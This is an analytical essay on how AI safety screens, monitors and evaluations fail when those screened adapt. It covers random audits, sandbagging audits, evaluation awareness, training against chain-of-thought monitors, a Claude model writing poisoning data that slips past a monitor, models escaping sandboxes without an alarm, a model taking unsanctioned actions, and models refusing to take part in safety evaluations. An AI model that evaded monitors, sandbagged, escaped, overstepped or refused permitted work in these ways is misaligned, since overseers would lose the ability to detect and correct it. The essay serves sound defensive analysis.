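In an inspection game, an inspector with a limited budget tries to catch people who decide whether to break a rule. Take 10,000 transcripts, of which 100 are harmful, and a budget of 500 examinations. One plan examines the 500 highest-scoring transcripts, which normally include 80 harmful ones. The other examines the top 400, which normally include 76, and a random 100 of the rest. People who adapt always stay below the threshold, and examiners make no mistakes:

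| Harmful transcripts found | 500 by score | 400 by score, 100 at random |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody adapts | 80 | about 76 |
| Half adapt | 40 | about 39 |
| Everyone adapts | 0 | about 1 |

The random checks increase the number of harmful cases found only if more than about four-fifths of those cases adapt. But if everyone adapts, the team finds nothing under the first plan and may conclude that there is nothing to find. Under the second, it has about a 65% chance of finding at least one case, which would show that people are getting past the screen. The random checks also serve as a small audit of rejects.

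Random checks can deter people too. If p is the chance of getting caught, G the gain from breaking the rule undetected and L the loss when caught, breaking the rule doesn't pay when

p × L > (1 − p) × G

Here p is about 1%, so L must be roughly 95 times G. A company that could lose permission to sell its model might face a loss that large, but someone using a free account under a false name wouldn't.

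*Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) works out how much checking is needed when people can either meet a standard honestly or fake it. In its example, a loan applicant can earn a credential at a cost of 0.6 or misreport assets at a cost of 0.2. An applicant who is caught also loses 2, which covers the forfeited loan and a penalty. If the lender detects 5% of false reports, lying costs 0.2 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.3 on average, so the applicant lies. If it detects 40%, lying costs 1.0 on average, so the applicant earns the credential. The two options cost the same at a detection rate of 20%.

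Applicants respond only to the detection rate multiplied by the loss, so a lender could halve the rate and double the loss without changing their behaviour. The two policies differ for honest applicants, because checks sometimes wrongly flag them. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti show that a firm that doesn't bear this harm prefers severe penalties and few checks, while a planner who counts it prefers mild penalties and many checks. They also find that the best amount of checking is the least that deters lying.

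### Developers and users

A developer may deliberately stop training just below a legal compute threshold, or may end up below it without trying because its methods are efficient. Developers can also tune a model to a test unintentionally. Suppose a company trains 20 equally safe versions of a model, measures the safety of each with a typical error of two points, and releases the one with the best score. On average, that score will be almost four points too high.

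Using several tests reduces this problem, as the experiments of Chen and colleagues with single and multiple benchmarks suggest.

Some users reword a refused request to get around a safeguard, others because they think the model misunderstood. Both keep trying until something works, so the screen can fail in the same way for both. Angell and colleagues found that even rewording that isn't meant to make a request more effective can greatly raise the risk. The form of a request also matters, since the selected Gemini probe missed attacks spread over a conversation three times as often as short ones.

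### Training against a monitor

Training can adapt a model to a monitor even if the model doesn't intend to deceive anyone. Suppose a model cheats in 100 training tasks and a monitor catches 90 of them. If the developer penalises the cheating that the monitor flags, and this removes only that cheating, the model still cheats in the other ten tasks. Cheating has fallen by 90%, but the monitor catches none of what remains. The result could be better if the penalty discourages all cheating, or worse if the model learns to cheat more in ways the monitor misses.

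The risk is greatest for monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes this monitoring as promising but possibly fragile, and recommends that developers consider it when making training decisions. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) identifies two ways ordinary development can weaken it. Reinforcement learning and model-generated training data can make models better at controlling what their reasoning contains, and models that predict text better can solve more problems without writing any reasoning. The paper describes both abilities as imperfect measures of how hard a model is to monitor.

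Screens for training data have a similar weakness. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) instructed a Claude model to write data that would make a small research model misaligned without alerting a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses in production. Claude could practise against the monitor and succeeded after enough attempts. The researchers never deployed the resulting models, and such monitors are only one of Anthropic's defences.

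An attacker who keeps trying can get past even a screen with a very low miss rate. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of 300 attempts passes is 95%. An attacker who learns from each rejection will probably need fewer attempts.

### Models that recognise a test

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could distinguish evaluations from real use, using 413 transcripts from evaluations and 333 from real use. The models' AUROC, a measure of ranking quality, ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. In each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model scored highest.

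The exact figures depend on the method. Questions that worked well for one model could do little better than chance for another, and the model that had produced a transcript accounted for about 11% of the variation in the models' verdicts on real transcripts. Li and colleagues also asked the models directly, so they measured whether models can recognise a test when asked. A model with that ability may not think about being tested unprompted, or may think about it and behave the same way.

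For safety, how much a model changes its behaviour when it recognises a test matters more than how often it recognises one. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the runs it classifies as real use and 2% of the runs it classifies as tests. If it recognises 80% of tests, evaluators will measure a rate of 3.6% (0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 10%), about a third of the rate in real use. If recognising a test has no effect on its behaviour, they will measure the correct rate however often it does so.

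The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they say they are being tested, but also an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that Anthropic's analysis of Claude Mythos 5.2's internal activity linked test recognition to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. Anthropic doesn't report whether those choices made the model look safer or less safe, or by how much.

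A model can behave differently in tests without planning to. If its training included many artificial scenarios in which developers penalised bad behaviour, it may have learned to be more careful in situations that look artificial.

### Deliberate underperformance

A model that sandbags, or deliberately underperforms, on a test for dangerous abilities can avoid triggering a closer examination. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team trained two models to underperform on some tests and prepared three harmless models with odd behaviors as decoys. A second team spent 160 person-hours trying to identify the sandbagging models by reading transcripts, trying prompts and using probes. It identified one of the two and wrongly flagged all three harmless models.

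In a second phase, the investigators could also train the models. Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored the sandbaggers' full performance, and the team identified the one it had missed. But the same training sometimes improved harmless models too, so the team still classified only two of the five correctly. Evaluators can therefore use this training to measure a model's real ability even if they can't tell whether it was sandbagging. The researchers had trained their models directly to underperform, so the method may work less well on models that underperform for reasons of their own. Developers could also cause underperformance by accident, for example by trying to remove a dangerous ability and only hiding it.

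Another approach comes from tests for people who fake memory problems. Someone who doesn't know the answers to 100 four-choice questions should get about 25 right by guessing. A score of 10 suggests the person knows the answers and is avoiding them. But when told to do badly, the small models in *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) favoured certain answer positions and didn't specifically avoid the correct answers, so a test that looks for scores below chance could easily miss them.

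### AISI's report of December 2026

UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that monitors depend on are weakening. Some are weakening faster than the institute had anticipated, according to the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026). The Chinese outlet 凤凰网, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives these results:

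- **Unwritten reasoning:** without writing out any working, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes.
- **Control over written reasoning:** recent models were better at leaving out specified content when told to, but they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.
- **Actions:** researchers told models to escape from simulated sandboxes, which are closed test environments, while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models.

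The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused, so unnoticed escapes occurred in about 16% of all runs. It counts attempts in which the model both escaped and avoided an alarm, so it isn't the monitor's miss rate and would rise if newer models were simply better at escaping. The model was a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes long reasoning, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

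### Can behavioural tests show that a model isn't scheming?

A scheming model is one that intentionally tries to subvert its developers' safety measures. Redwood Research's *Behavioral red-teaming is unlikely to produce clear, strong evidence* argues that searching for bad behaviour can reveal a schemer but is unlikely to rule one out. The argument uses the Bayes factor, which measures how strongly a clean result favours the innocent explanation:

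B = P(clean result if not scheming)/P(clean result if scheming)

Redwood wants a procedure that blocks 95% of schemers and only 10% of other models, which would make other models about 20 times as likely to pass as schemers. It thinks red-teaming might make them twice as likely to pass. If a developer starts with a 20% suspicion that its model is scheming, a pass lowers this to 11% when the ratio is 2 and to about 1% when it is 20.

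Redwood expects weak evidence for two main reasons. A schemer might misbehave only when it is confident the situation is real, or it might misbehave very rarely. Suppose a developer tests 100,000 inputs and users later send 100 million. A model that misbehaves on one input in a million has about a 10% chance of doing so during testing, but would do so about 100 times in use.

Almost any model will behave badly on some input if the search is intensive enough, so searching harder doesn't solve the problem. The developer then has to decide whether the bad behaviour indicates scheming, an honest mistake or just an extremely unusual input. Convincing outsiders would be even harder, because the developer could bias the many judgements involved in this decision.

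AISI's own testing is an example of this asymmetry. In the incident its security team noticed in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). That is clear evidence of a problem, though not necessarily of scheming. Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the cause was improved training or the models recognising the test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

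A result with no confirmed misbehaviour can be hard to interpret. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested four frontier models and found no confirmed sabotage of safety research, but two Claude models frequently refused to take part. A refusal isn't sabotage, but it prevents evaluators from seeing how the model would have done the work.

One reply to Redwood is that weak evidence adds up, but this holds only if the tests don't share a weakness. Five independent tests with a factor of 2 each would give a combined factor of 32. If half of all schemers would recognise every test, however, at least half would pass them all, and the combined factor could not exceed 2.

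A better reply is that researchers can try to remove the shared weakness. *A Calibrated Instrument* describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its internal activations so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users. If this also works on models that developed such a difference without being deliberately trained to, a clean result would be stronger evidence. Evaluators would need access to the model's internals, and they would have to show that the adjustment had stopped the model from recognising the test.

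Redwood's argument also assumes a capable and consistent schemer. Redwood accepts that the weakest schemers might be careless enough to get caught, and that acting rarely doesn't help a model with only a few opportunities to cause serious harm. It therefore recommends red-teaming as one part of a plan, alongside safeguards designed to work even if the model is scheming. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026) found that experts disagree about whether tempting test scenarios provide meaningful evidence at all.

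### Defences

Random examination is the only usual defence that doesn't depend on predicting how those being screened will adapt. If the sample comes from real use, it also avoids the problem of models recognising artificial tests, although they may still behave differently if they know someone is monitoring them. Its main weakness is that detecting rare harms requires very large samples. It also deters only those who understand the risk of getting caught and have something to lose, which may not include a model whose behaviour is simply a product of training.

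A developer can also hold a screen back from training, so that the model never receives rewards or penalties based on it. The screen loses its independence if the developer keeps retraining until the model passes. Suppose a held-back screen catches a faulty version half the time, and each retrained version is still faulty but has an independent chance of passing. The developer then has a 97% chance of getting a pass within five versions. To keep the screen useful, the developer has to limit how often it uses the screen and record every failure.

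Varying the screens makes it harder to adapt to any one of them. If a team picks one of three screens at random, each with a recall of 80%, someone who can evade only one still has a 53% chance of being caught. If the screens take little compute, the team can run all three on everything. Neither approach helps much if the same change evades all three, which is likely when the screens are similar language models.

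Replacing a screen periodically helps until people or models adapt to the new one. If a screen's recall falls from 80% to 30% after four weeks, replacing it every 12 weeks gives an average recall of 47%, and replacing it every six weeks gives 63%. Expert testers got around some safeguards within hours, so replacing screens every few weeks may be too slow against skilled attackers. But a team that keeps its transcripts can still run each new screen on them to find harm that earlier screens missed. Each new screen also has to be calibrated, and changing screens makes it harder to tell whether a change in the number of findings comes from the model or the screen.

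### What secrecy costs

Keeping a screen secret makes it harder to evade, but it also stops outsiders from checking the screen's recall, reproducing its results or noticing that a company loosened the threshold after seeing a bad score. A law can't rely on a secret rule, because companies need to know whether it applies to them.

Complete secrecy can also weaken deterrence. In Ebrahimi and Franceschetti's model, applicants know the chance of detection and the penalty before they decide whether to lie. A company could publish how many items it examines at random and what happens to rule-breakers, without revealing which items it will choose.

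The company could share the screen confidentially with an outside auditor, with its threshold fixed before testing begins, and publish the screen after replacing it. The public would still have to trust the auditor, and the auditor would need the right to publish unfavourable findings. Even then, outsiders can't check the findings if the company removes the supporting evidence, as Anthropic did with much of METR's October 2026 assessment.
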